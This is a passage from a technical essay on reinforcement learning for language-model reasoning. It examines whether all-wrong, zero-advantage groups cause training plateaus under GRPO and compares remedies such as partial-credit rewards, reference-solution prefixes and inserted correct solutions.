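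If a signal from all-wrong groups shortened plateaus, the benefit should appear early in training. In Le and colleagues' accuracy plots, however, the smaller model trained with their method matched the GRPO version for about the first 500 of 672 updates and then became more accurate. By then, more of its zero-advantage groups were all correct, so the gain more likely came from reinforcing solutions that already worked.

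The larger model started with mostly failures, and its results under the two methods did differ early. Accuracy under GRPO fell sharply during the first 200 updates before recovering, while accuracy under RL-ZVP climbed smoothly. This suggests that the extra signal made early training more stable. But the GRPO curve dipped rather than staying flat and then jumping, and test accuracy doesn't show when the model first solved each training problem.

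### Correlations that could run either way

Zhang and colleagues support AERO with a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong problems and test performance. They compared a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO at several checkpoints and divided each score by the better of the two at that checkpoint, so one version always scores 1. If the same version is ahead throughout, the points form two clusters, and the correlation mostly reflects the fact that the better-trained model failed on fewer problems.

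Causation could easily run the other way, since a model that has learned more gets fewer groups entirely wrong. The two measures also overlap, because both depend on how often the model solves mathematics problems. AERO's results are a better test. AERO reduced the share of all-wrong groups by about a quarter, and the gains in mathematics were around one point or less.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports a similar correlation, −0.785, between the share of zero-advantage groups in the first 100 steps and final accuracy across 245 training set-ups. Here the share was measured before the accuracy, so final accuracy can't have caused it, but a third factor could still have caused both. The set-ups combined five model sizes, seven levels of difficulty and seven group sizes, and a small model working on hard problems will fail more at the start and score lower at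 the end.

The researchers set the group size themselves, so varying it alone avoids this problem. When they did, most of the benefit came from increasing the group size from two answers to three. The early share helps identify runs that are likely to do badly, but the correlation doesn't show that lowering the share would fix them.

### Reaching a problem with no successes

None of these methods gives the model new information about how to solve a problem. *What Broke & Why* recommends "a reward with a range, or an algorithm that refuses unanimous groups". Refusing unanimous groups changes which problems enter the update, whereas with a graded reward the model can learn from eight wrong answers, as long as the grades track real progress.

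Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, get such grades from a second language model, which uses a reference solution to find the first error in each wrong answer. An answer that goes wrong at the third of five steps scores 2/5, and the program turns this score into a reward. Wrong answers then usually receive different rewards, so GRPO can favour the better ones.

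The researchers prove that this speeds up learning in a toy problem with two steps and a perfect judge. They report that in experiments with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, it helped most in the early and middle parts of training, when all-wrong groups were common. This timing fits the idea that these groups were holding training back, though the gains varied between benchmarks. Partial credit can also stop rising before the model reaches a full solution, as the DELTA warm-ups showed.

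The program can also put the opening of a reference solution into the prompt and let the model continue, as in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026). A longer opening makes the problem easier, so the program adjusts the length to aim for a chosen success rate. It gives no help on problems the model can already solve often enough.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, after an all-wrong group, extra guided attempts are more likely to produce a success than the same number of unguided ones exactly when the guided success rate $s$ exceeds the pass rate $p$. If $p$ is 0.1% and $s$ is 10%, eight guided attempts have a 57% chance of at least one success, compared with 0.8% for eight unguided ones.

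*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) inserts correct solutions straight into all-wrong groups. The model tries to complete the reference solution from different points, and suitable completions replace some of the failures. If there are none, the program inserts the reference solution itself. The expected update is then proportional to the gradient of

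$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\nu),$$

where $Q$ is the distribution of inserted solutions and $\nu$ is the distribution of the model's own correct answers.

The first term removes the cause of the slow start, because its gradient lacks the factor $p(1-p)$ found in an ordinary mean-centred update. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the gradient is about a thousand times larger without that factor. In the one-parameter model, the pass rate would then follow a logistic curve, which has no long plateau. The second term pulls the model towards the inserted solutions, which may be very different from anything it would write itself. Imitating correct solutions also failed to help with the "unlearnable" problems, so having a correct solution to learn from isn't always enough.

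Inserted solutions supply both a signal and new information, so even if they end a plateau, we can't conclude that zero-advantage groups caused it. A fixed reference supplies the signal without the information, so comparing the two methods would help separate the effects of each. None of these studies made that comparison in a run with a known plateau.

DELTA would be a good place to test this. Sun and colleagues have already made its jump happen earlier by replaying previous correct answers, but that method needs at least one success first. A fuller test would repeat the run several times with ordinary GRPO, dynamic sampling, sign advantages and inserted solutions, and plot each pass rate against the number of rollouts. If the missing signal delays the jump, sign advantages should make it happen earlier. If a shortage of correct answers delays it, sign advantages should have little effect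 and inserted solutions a large one.
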